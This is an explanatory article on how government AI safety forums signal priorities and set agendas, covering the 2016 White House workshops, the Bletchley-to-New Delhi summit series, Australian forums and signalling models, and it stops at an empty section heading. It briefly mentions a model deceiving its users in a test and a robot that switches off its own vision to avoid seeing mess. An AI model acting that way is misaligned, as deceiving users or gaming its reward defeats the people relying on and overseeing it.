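# Government AI safety forums: how officials use them to signal priorities and shape the agenda

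## What government AI safety forums are and who listens to them

A government AI safety forum is a conference, summit or public meeting on AI safety that a government body runs, co-hosts or uses as an official platform. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of a system. Since 2023, heads of government and ministers have held four international summits on AI, starting with one on safety at Bletchley Park in England. Smaller meetings include sessions where government scientists compare test methods, national conferences, and university events with a minister on the programme. People attend these forums to learn about the technology and, like those who read the speeches afterwards, to work out what a government plans to do.

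On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance spoke at the third summit, in the Grand Palais in Paris. Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that he told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and he warned that too much regulation could cripple the industry.

Listeners drew conclusions from the speech at once, though it changed no law. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, declared the same day in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that Vance had reset the worldwide discussion of AI policy. This was a forecast, since nobody could yet know whether any government would change course. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed "a much-needed paradigm shift" and pointed to Britain, which had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security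 Institute, as a sign that other countries were moving the same way. The two events fell close together, but that is weak evidence that one caused the other. In the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), reporters interpreted the speech as a rebuke to European governments and saw a widening rift over the technology's future.

An official's own civil servants listen too. They seldom publish what they conclude, but a speech's instructions to them are sometimes clear. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney on 7 July 2026, Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that his government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", and he listed consumer law, therapeutic goods, workplace safety and online safety. Staff at the medicines regulator could learn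 from that sentence that AI was now part of their job. The companies that the regulator oversees could learn the same from MLex's *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026), which carried the passage to the regulatory news service's subscribers the next day.

### Four kinds of forum

Forums differ in who chooses the subject and who is responsible for the result. At a summit of leaders or ministers, the host government chooses the title, sends the invitations and drafts the text that others are asked to sign. Technical meetings of AI safety institutes are lower-profile. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and their staff meet mainly through the International Network that they launched in November 2024. A third kind of forum is a national conference run by a department or executive office, which controls the programme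 and often has universities as partners. Officials also speak at conferences that others organise.

The Australian AI Safety Forum is of this last kind, despite its official-sounding name. According to the Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*, a committee of six organised the first one with support from several parts of the University of Sydney, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy and others. A deputy secretary of the federal industry department opened it. Charlton has also spoken at events run by other hosts, giving his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* at a newspaper's event and his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption* at a university institute's.

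When a government writes a forum's programme, observers can infer its priorities from which risks get a plenary session, which get a side room and which get nothing. When someone else organises the conference, the programme is evidence of the organisers' priorities, and a minister controls only whether to attend and what to say. For example, an independent conference of safety researchers in Sydney shows that Australia has safety researchers, but not that its government chose the topic.

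### Signals and agendas

A policy signal is a public act or statement from which others infer what a government intends to do. Different listeners can infer different things from the same signal. Charlton promised that existing laws would be "strengthened, where they need to be, with new powers and tougher enforcement", which left open whether there would be a new statute. Three days later, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, interpreted this in her bulletin *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) as a sign that new powers were under consideration. Weatherall, a legal scholar who had sat on the committee that organised the 2024 forum, responded to the same speech in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) by asking for more ambition.

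Most of what officials say from a stage is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that speakers can make without giving anything up. The term doesn't imply that they are lying. A minister's sincere promise is still cheap talk if an insincere minister could have made it just as easily.

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for a government to imitate if it lacked the stated intention. An expensive summit in a palace is weak evidence that a government plans to regulate, because a government that only wants the photographs will pay for it just as readily. Several years of salaries for people who test AI models are a better sign, because a government with no interest in the results has less reason to keep paying. The strength of that sign depends on the size of the institute, since a bluffing government could afford a small enough one.

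Signals concern what a government will do, while agenda-setting is the earlier process of influencing which problems get attention, as distinct from which solutions are chosen. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, observes that policymakers face far more problems than they have time or resources for, so only some reach a government's agenda. He also asks why some policies get that far but are never adopted. A forum can succeed fully at setting the agenda without any policy being adopted.

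The political scientist John Kingdon wrote the best-known account of how subjects get on the agenda, first published in 1984. He defined an agenda as the subjects that officials, and the people close to them, are paying serious attention to at a given time. The updated edition of *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 2013) describes three streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop policies, often long before anyone asks for them; Mallinson (2024), in a university lecture, describes these as "solutions looking for problems". The third is politics, including elections, changes of minister and the public mood. The streams run more or less independently, and a subject moves on to the agenda for decision when they join, at a moment Kingdon calls a policy window.

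For AI safety, the problem might be a test in which a model deceives its users, and the solution already available might be a proposal for a government testing institute. A forum helps connect the two because officials need something to announce by the date it meets, and people with proposals know when to send them in. But a forum cannot create the political conditions for adopting a proposal. The people in Paris who worried about advanced AI had much the same concerns and many of the same proposals as they had taken to Bletchley fifteen months before, but the United States now had a new administration.

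Kingdon explains how subjects get onto the agenda, but in 1962 two other political scientists, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, had looked at how they stay off it. Scholars of power at the time tended to study decisions and count who won them. In "Two Faces of Power", Bachrach and Baratz objected that this misses cases in which someone keeps a question from ever coming up for decision by confining public debate to matters that do that person no harm. They called this "nondecision-making". Looking back on the article, Stone (2006) thought that they were trying to describe a fundamental feature of the political process rather than continue an old argument about who rules.

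A forum's host can easily use this second kind of power, because it can leave a subject off the programme without arguing against it. But omissions are hard to interpret, since a session may be missing because of hostility, ignorance or a shortage of rooms. Showing that a host suppressed a subject requires evidence that the host refused a request to include it, or that somebody asked the host to leave it out. Some written requests to leave a subject out survive from an early American case.

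### The White House workshops of 2016

On 3 May 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced four public workshops on AI. Ed Felten, a deputy chief technology officer, made the announcement, which Robohub reproduced in *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). He wanted to "spur public dialogue" and gather material for a public report by the end of the year. He also said that a new federal interagency committee would first meet the following week.

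The White House workshops on artificial intelligence drew attention before they took place. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that nothing shows that a topic "has arrived" like a series of White House workshops about it. Inside Privacy (2016), a law firm's blog, reported the workshops' titles and dates and the risks that the White House had mentioned, including job losses.

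The office later added a fifth event. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists all five: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, emerging topics in Palo Alto on 23 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. Universities or professional associations co-hosted each one. More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington event online. The Council said the events were meant to help government officials learn from experts and the public, so officials were an intended audience.

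One of the five workshops was about safety, and Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted it. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) announced 17 technical experts, with speakers from the military research agency DARPA, the National Security Council, Google, Microsoft and Uber. *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016) states the workshop's premise that lack of confidence in the safety of AI systems had become the main limit on their use. The hosts gave the example of a self-driving car passing through highway roadworks on a rainy night. They asked how AI researchers, the people who build applications and the engineers who certify that systems are safe could work together.

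The university also held a technical meeting the day before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and now head of the AI company Anthropic, as a speaker at that meeting but not at the public event. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper with Amodei as first author, used a cleaning robot to illustrate how a machine can go wrong. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for instance, may switch off its own vision. In October the Council quoted the paper's five problems at length and counted Amodei as a speaker at the workshop. It had merged the side meeting with the official event, which happens fairly often at forums with more than one host.

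In its report of 12 October, the Council said that a common theme from Pittsburgh was the need to connect AI with safety engineering, the older field behind aircraft and power plants. In Recommendation 19, it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. This closely matches the question the hosts had printed in their invitation. The experts might have reached the same conclusion without it, but this is still a fair small example of a host setting the agenda. The recommendation also required nothing of federal agencies, because the Council gave the work to the professions.

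The Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", reasoning that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It did support research on longer-term capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on those long-term dangers, nonetheless called the result "very promising" in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), and noted that the White House had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk. That acknowledgement was progress for people who had been outside the government's discussions.

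The science office had also asked for written comments, and Felten and Lyons (2016) released all 161 responses in September. MIRI reprinted a selection, in which two camps tried to shape the agenda. Nick Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, suggested four research topics that the government could take up, including how to ensure that people can always interrupt an AI system. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for safety research before serious problems occurred. In the other camp, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials to "refrain from framing discussions of AI in alarming terms". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is.

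These requests were made openly in a public consultation, which is far from the quieter suppression Bachrach and Baratz had in mind, and the White House held its safety workshop before the comments closed. But the requests show who wanted the subject to get little attention. The Chamber of Commerce, which made this case then, also applauded Vance in 2025. The White House's view had changed in those nine years, but the Chamber's hardly had.

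Any momentum the workshops created had little time to have an effect. The Council reported four weeks before the presidential election, and the administration that had commissioned the work left office in January 2017.

### The summit series

The next higher-ranking forum came seven years later. In June 2023 news broke that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. In November his government brought a small group of governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Other governments hosted the summits that followed.

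| Date | Place | Host body | Official title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | UK government | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | Governments of South Korea and the UK | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | French government, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | India AI Impact Summit |
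| June 2027 (planned) | Geneva, Switzerland | Swiss government | AI Summit |

The audience has grown over the series. Bletchley had representatives of 29 governments and executives from a handful of AI companies. Paris drew over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries. In New Delhi, the organisers ran a public exhibition with over 300 exhibitors alongside the leaders' meeting, and kept it open an extra day because so many people came. They also set up seven working groups on subjects from economic growth to science, one of which was on safe and trusted AI.

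## How the host sets the agenda before the meeting

The Indian government set up those working groups before the summit opened, when a host has most of its influence. The host chooses the title, scope and guests, and has usually circulated background papers, written the programme and settled the text before any delegate arrives. This preparation is easiest to examine for the Bletchley summit because the UK government published most of the documents.

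Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace the idea of a British AI summit to a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 suggested holding one in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI, and thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. In May 2023, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and discussed existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. They argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, and Sunak announced one the next month.

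In Kingdon's terms, a five-year-old solution had been attached to a different problem from the one the Lords had in mind. Others besides the three executives were pressing this new problem. In March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. On 30 May researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Because these events were so close together, we can't tell from their order how much the meeting with Sunak added.

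### Title and scope

"AI safety" can mean many things. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, the UK government used the term to cover physical, psychological and economic harms, whether to one person or to the whole world.

Officials then restricted the scope to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. One was misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, in which advanced systems might stop acting in line with human values and intentions. The government explicitly excluded misinformation, bias and discrimination, and possible large-scale job automation. Without dismissing these issues, it argued that national policy and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better places to deal with them. This division of labour is reasonable if the other bodies do their part, but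 the host of a two-day summit can't ensure that.

Officials accepted that some narrow AI, meaning systems built for a specific task, might be dangerous enough to fall within the summit's scope. But the law firm Allen & Overy, in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, took the scope to exclude narrow systems such as the image generator DALL·E 3. On that reading, delegates could discuss a chatbot that helps write propaganda but not a program that only makes fake photographs.

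The UK government published five objectives on 4 September, eight weeks before the meeting, and its closing statement as chair reported progress on each. The first objective was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI "and the need for action". A delegate who doubted that frontier AI posed any special risk would therefore have had to dispute the meeting's purpose before discussing its contents.

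### Background papers

A week before the summit, the UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on what the most capable models could do and how they might cause harm. Eight outside experts reviewed the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, who had publicly warned of catastrophic risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist better known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The government said the paper didn't represent its policy or the reviewers' views.

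That disclaimer let the government, as host, choose what people would discuss without having to defend every claim. The text was also more cautious than critics of the summit might expect. A forum post from the same week, *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI: capabilities and risks” Discussion Paper*, reproduces the passage on catastrophic loss of control, which officials called "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Loss of control was on the agenda as something to debate, but it still got its own roundtable, while the automation of jobs, which is not hypothetical in the same sense, did not.

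In an annex on future risks, the Government Office for Science, or GO-Science (2023), drew on more than 50 experts and on research that its staff had begun in April, two months before Sunak announced the summit. So officials already had material on frontier AI when they needed a programme. They also prepared a second paper, on safety practices that developers could adopt, and seven companies published their safety policies in response, according to a ministerial statement to UK Parliament. This gave the companies work to do before the meeting and gave ministers something to discuss with them.

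### The guest list

Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, expected about 100 people. He cited the small venue and the aim of a tightly focused meeting, and planned a rough split between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

The UK government's final list has 120 organisations: 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 from industry and related fields, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. Companies didn't dominate the list by number, but UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 of the 40 in the industry group as based in the United States.

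In *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the London defence think tank RUSI, Stephanie Hare called civil society "noticeably absent". She meant trade unions, human rights and civil liberties groups, children's organisations and environmental groups. The final list supports only part of her complaint. It included the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which all work on discrimination, labour or civil liberties. No trade union was on it, although the government had named mass automation as one of AI's wider risks. The government had assigned that risk to other forums, so it had less reason to invite the people who would have raised it.

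China was the most disputed guest. Some Conservative politicians wanted to exclude it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less. Sunak defended the invitation at the Royal Society on 26 October. There could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers, he said, according to a transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*. The South China Morning Post's *UK PM Rishi Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reported that he still couldn't guarantee China would come. A Chinese delegation did attend, along with Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

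On the second day, however, Sunak invited only a smaller group to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), his statement on that session, names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The group included Mistral AI, a French start-up then less than a year old, but not China, India, Brazil, Kenya or any other country in Africa or Latin America.

### Sessions and side events

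The UK government's programme for the first day had eight roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Bias, election disruption, online safety and global inequality all shared the roundtable on integration into society, so the organisers did include some of the excluded subjects, but only where frontier AI was the cause.

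The wording of a session title can also narrow a debate. The roundtable on companies asked what frontier developers should do "to scale responsibly". It covered risk thresholds and promises to take specific precautions, but anyone who thought developers should stop scaling had to start by rejecting the question. The organisers must have known of that view, because Ian Hogarth, who ran the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, had signed the open letter calling for a pause. This is closer to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by nondecision-making than a simple gap in the programme would be, though no published record shows that anyone asked for a session on a pause and was refused.

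People without a seat at Bletchley could take part in side events. The UK government counted 24, run with partners that included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. Participants largely accepted the risks on the summit's agenda but added deepfakes, financial crime, job losses, biased decisions and autonomous weapons. Officials published a summary on 31 October, the day before the summit began.

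The government had promised that the results of the four official side events would feed directly into its planning, but two of them took place too late to influence the choice of published topics. Officials published the programme on 16 October, while techUK held its event on the 17th and the Royal Society on the 25th. Those two discussions might still have influenced what ministers said at the summit. Participants in the side events wanted a shared assessment of the evidence on AI's risks, and the summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. This doesn't establish that their request led to the report, since Sunak's officials may well have wanted the same thing already.

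### The text

Leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, usually negotiate a summit's joint declaration in the weeks before the meeting. Clifford and his fellow representative Jonathan Black began talks with other countries and AI companies in early September. The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the day the roundtables met. The roundtables' conclusions came out at the end of the summit, too late to affect the declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had already agreed.

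Preparation mattered more because each government could refuse to sign the declaration. A host that wants both the United States and China to sign has to find out early what either would reject, and may drop it before most delegates have seen a draft. A subject's absence from a declaration is therefore weaker evidence of the host's own priorities than its absence from the programme.

### Wider agendas in Paris and New Delhi

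The Seoul organisers added innovation and inclusivity to safety but kept the meeting to about 30 governments. France broadened the meeting much further. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a paper by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, described the plans a month beforehand. The summit had five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI. Safety became one subject within the workstream on trust. The organisers invited about 90 countries and added two days of science, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events.

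This design included most of what Bletchley had excluded. Work had no roundtable in 2023 but now had a workstream, and countries that build few advanced models had more reason to attend. Dennis and colleagues welcomed some of this but feared it would dilute safety efforts and weaken follow-up on earlier promises. The French also began their diplomacy early. Presidents Macron and Xi agreed a joint declaration on AI in May 2024, nine months before the summit, and the summit's leadership visited Beijing that November.

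India changed who attended even more than it changed the subject. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants for New Delhi, hundreds of times as many as in Paris. The two counts don't measure the same thing, because New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and its total counts exhibition visitors and ministers equally. The figure is good evidence of public interest but very little evidence of how many people influenced the result.

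The themes reflected India's position as a country that mostly uses AI systems built elsewhere: wider access to computing power and other resources, products suited to local needs, and "sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on. The Indian government also accredited events run by other organisations and put some civil-society sessions on the main programme. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), four people who had helped to run one of the side events praised this openness but also described its limits. The organisers didn't admit civil society on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present.

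Scheduling also kept people out. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, observed that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She said this on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room, in the last slot of the last day.

### The case for a narrow remit

In all these cases the host made the main decisions, and each new host could start again. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo written before the Paris summit, proposed to change that. Its lead authors included Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on Bletchley, and two of its 30 contributors worked at Google DeepMind, so the memo shows what some insiders wanted. It breaks the design of a summit series into five choices.

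| Choice | Options | What Velasco and colleagues recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation among regions; joint hosts | Bidding within a rotation of regions, settled two years ahead |
| Who runs the office | The host, with a small working group; a core team that stays on; an independent secretariat | A core team that stays on from summit to summit |
| Who attends | The host's choice; members who meet set criteria; a core group plus guests; every country | Two tracks, one small and one broad |
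| Who sets the agenda | The host; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts, with a roadmap covering several years |
| How often | Yearly, with work in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

The proposal centres on two tracks. Countries with strong AI industries or relevant rules would use the first to negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies present, perhaps as observers. The second would be open to many more countries and would cover AI's public benefits and wider effects, with the host setting the agenda. This would keep advanced AI under discussion even when the host has other interests, while still giving the host a track of its own to run.

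The plan would also decide who has a say. Velasco and colleagues suggested 16 possible members for the first track, none of them in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley declaration, but under this plan they would probably move to the track for discussing benefits while other countries negotiated over the risks. The memo's justification is that smaller groups reach agreements more easily and that the United Nations already includes everyone, though this might not satisfy governments that lost their place.

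Lucia Velasco, the memo's first author, argued separately for a narrow remit in a post for GovAI, *The AI Summit Series*. She wanted future summits to concentrate on advanced AI, work closely with the AI safety institutes and continue to include companies and civil society. She argued that leaders and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, Davos, a UNESCO summit and several other meetings to attend, and will send deputies to another general discussion of AI. A broad agenda also divides senior people's attention among too many topics and makes it harder for a new host to build on the previous host's work.

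Velasco also pointed out that most of the early successes concerned advanced AI. This is weaker support than it looks, because hosts who invite frontier developers to discuss frontier risks will naturally come away with agreements on those risks. Bletchley and Seoul show that a narrow summit can produce results on its own subject, but not that a summit on jobs or discrimination would have produced less with the same prime-ministerial effort behind it.

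Governments had adopted little of the Oxford plan by April 2026. Hickok and colleagues found no central secretariat, no multi-year agenda and no open process for choosing hosts. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, well short of two years' notice.

### Extreme risks and present harms

Critics of the Bletchley summit's scope thought it could draw attention away from the subjects it left to other forums. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that the government was concentrating on speculative catastrophes rather than harms that AI was already causing. If attention is limited, talk of extinction could make people care less about biased hiring software.

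Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but didn't lower concern about immediate harms, which worried people more in any case.

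This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which one fear drives out another in people's minds. But Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public shortly after they had read a few headlines, and the critics were mostly worried about governments. A survey respondent can be very concerned about two things at once, while a minister with one day and eight roundtables, or an official with a fixed budget, has to choose. The experiments can't show whether frontier AI took time or money from work on discrimination inside the British government, because they didn't study officials or measure budgets.

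The later summits offer only suggestive evidence on whether frontier risk had been crowding out present harms. If it had, those harms should have received more attention once hosts moved safety down the agenda. Alanoca and Okolo argue that Paris and New Delhi instead turned from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions, and that the organisers never put societal impact at the centre. This is a judgement by critics, and nobody seems to have counted the session hours given to each topic. If they are right, people who worry about extreme risks and people who worry about present ones were competing less with each other than with governments' wish to promote their industries.

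### Companies and civil society

The other main objection is about who gets to influence the host. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this might happen in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, which made it the most common answer. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. Seven named the media, and seven named the industry's social status. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

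These counts record how many experts brought up a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works, and the interviews were about American policy rather than summits. Still, they explain why critics pay attention to the months before a meeting. With Bletchley, the suspicion is that three chief executives suggested a summit to the prime minister, that it concerned the risks they had discussed with him, and that their companies then sat in its smallest session.

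However, the subject could also have come from researchers with no AI company to protect, who were giving the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. Britain also didn't need a summit to persuade it against regulating quickly. Ritchie and colleagues show that its governments had preferred light regulation since about 2016, and that Sunak's had restated that policy in March 2023, before the executives came to see him. The companies had access and got an agenda that suited them, but it is much harder to show that they changed what the government would have done.

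Organisers also had practical reasons to invite developers. Sunak complained that only the developers were testing frontier models and that they shouldn't be "marking their own homework". But no law compelled them to let government scientists examine the models, so he needed their consent. Velasco and colleagues add that developers bring technical knowledge and are more likely to carry out an agreement they helped make. Velasco argues that the safety pledges companies made in Seoul couldn't have come from a forum like the G7, where only governments negotiate. These are strong reasons to include companies in talks about their own conduct, but poor reasons to let them help choose the topics, and none of them requires excluding civil society.

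Hickok and colleagues criticise a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They want governments, companies and civil society to deliberate in the same sessions. Velasco favours a much narrower summit but similarly proposed equal representation for each group on the planning committees, with governments keeping the final decision. A host could test how much such a committee matters by convening it before publishing the objectives. In 2023 that would have meant before 4 September, five weeks before the first official side event.

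## What a minister's speech commits a government to

Most people will hear only about the minister's speech, however carefully the host prepares the forum. A minister can promise action before anyone has drafted a bill, found the money or persuaded the rest of the cabinet. The speech is therefore good evidence of what the government will do next only if a government with no such plans would have been unlikely to give it.

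### When a signal separates governments

Michael Spence introduced economists' standard model of this problem in 1973, using the example of job applicants. An employer can't see which applicants are able, but if able people can get a degree more easily than others, a degree can identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose that some governments are committed to acting on AI safety, while others only want people to think so. Either kind gains a benefit B from being believed, such as votes or easier talks with allies. A given act costs a committed government c₁ and an uncommitted one c₂. The act separates the two kinds when

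c₁ < B < c₂

because committed governments then find it worth doing and uncommitted ones don't.

Suppose B is 10. Either government loses 1 by giving a speech, so both give it and listeners learn nothing. Either loses 8 by holding a lavish summit, which is still less than B, so both hold it. The committed government loses only 6 by founding a testing institute, since it wanted the results anyway, but the uncommitted one would lose 14, since some of the results may embarrass it. Only the committed government will found the institute. Listeners learn from the difference between the two governments' losses, so they learn nothing from the summit, even though the committed government loses more by it than by the institute.

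Real acts seldom separate committed governments from uncommitted ones so clearly. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can also handle acts that both kinds of government might take. In another invented example, a listener thinks there is a 0.40 chance that a government is committed, and that 90% of committed governments and 80% of uncommitted ones would give a speech on AI safety. Out of 100 such governments, 40 are committed, and 36 of those give the speech. Of the 60 uncommitted governments, 48 give it. The chance that a government giving the speech is committed is therefore 36/(36 + 48), or 0.43.

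Suppose also that 60% of committed governments would budget money for a testing institute, but only 10% of uncommitted ones would. Out of 100 governments, 24 committed and 6 uncommitted ones would then do so, so a budget line raises the listener's belief that a government is committed from 0.40 to 24/30, or 0.80. By the same reasoning, the absence of a budget line would lower her belief.

| What the listener sees | Committed governments (of 40) | Uncommitted governments (of 60) | Her belief afterwards |
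|---|---|---|---|
| A speech | 36 | 48 | 0.43 |
| No speech | 4 | 12 | 0.25 |
| A budget line | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| No budget line | 16 | 54 | 0.23 |

Silence changes her belief much more than the speech does, because few governments stay silent. This helps explain why Vance's refusal to talk about safety in Paris attracted so much attention. Once she has seen the budget line, the speech raises her belief only from 0.80 to 0.82 if the two acts are independent. In practice they rarely are, because ministers often give speeches about money they are about to announce.

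These percentages are guesses, and nobody seems to have counted how often governments act on such speeches. The model also treats a government as if it had one settled intention. A minister may intend to do everything in the speech while the treasurer refuses to fund any of it, and an election can replace both.

### Four kinds of cost

Spence's model requires a difference in cost but doesn't explain where it would come from in politics. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon, writing about threats of war, described two sources. A leader can tie her hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish her for breaking. Or she can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which she has to pay for no matter what happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, even though this made war more likely once someone challenged them. Leaders in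 the model also never bluffed, though Fearon admitted that real leaders sometimes do.

Kai Quek added two more mechanisms in 2021. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI.

- **Tied hands** cost nothing at first, but the government pays later if it breaks its word. Imbrie and colleagues include public policy statements and votes in international bodies.
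- **Sunk costs** fall at the start, as when a government builds large testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** continue over time. Examples are long-running checks on AI systems and records of how data centres use AI chips.
- **Reducible costs** also fall at the start, but the sender can recover some of them through what it does later. A developer that invests in models whose reasoning people can inspect may earn the money back if customers trust those models more.

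CSET's typology counts policy statements as costly signals, while economists would call most ministers' speeches cheap talk. Both can be right, because a statement commits a government only if others can tell when the government has broken it and can punish it for doing so. "The institute will open by April" meets the first condition, but "We will do whatever is necessary" doesn't, because the government decides what is necessary.

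Even a budget line is only a promise when the treasurer publishes it. It becomes an instalment cost as the government pays the salaries, and a later budget can end those payments, so the listener in the example should remain far from certain.

### Australia's unmet pledge

Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, the Seoul Declaration in 2024 and the Paris statement in 2025. None of them committed it to much. In Seoul, the signatories supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant institutions, but did not promise that each would found an institute.

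The Australian Government (2024) went further at home that September, opening a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, said Australians wanted stronger protections and "we've listened". A consultation takes officials' time but does not oblige the government to act afterwards.

The first Australian AI Safety Forum met in Sydney two months later. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, opened it, but this took a morning of her time at most, so her presence was weak evidence of any plan. The forum did bring together some of the people who would matter to plans for an AI safety institute. The Gradient Institute lists Chelle Adamson among the speakers and Greg Sadler, who runs the policy charity Good Ancestors, among the organisers. Adamson was later a contact for the department's briefings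 on an institute, and Sadler campaigned for one.

Before the 2025 election, Sadler argued in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute* that Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had yet to meet its commitments. He added that it was a bad time to break promises to partners such as Britain and South Korea. The declaration is loosely worded, so the government could have disputed that it had broken a commitment. But a government that argues in public about whether it made a promise looks evasive, so a campaigner can make a vague pledge somewhat harder to ignore.

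Sadler also argued that an institute would be politically safer than an Australian AI Act. An American technology industry association had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules, and a law might provoke a trade dispute. This was sensible advice for a government under pressure, but it means that founding an institute reveals less about a government's intentions, because a government that wanted to avoid passing a law would also find an institute attractive.

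### The briefing of November 2025

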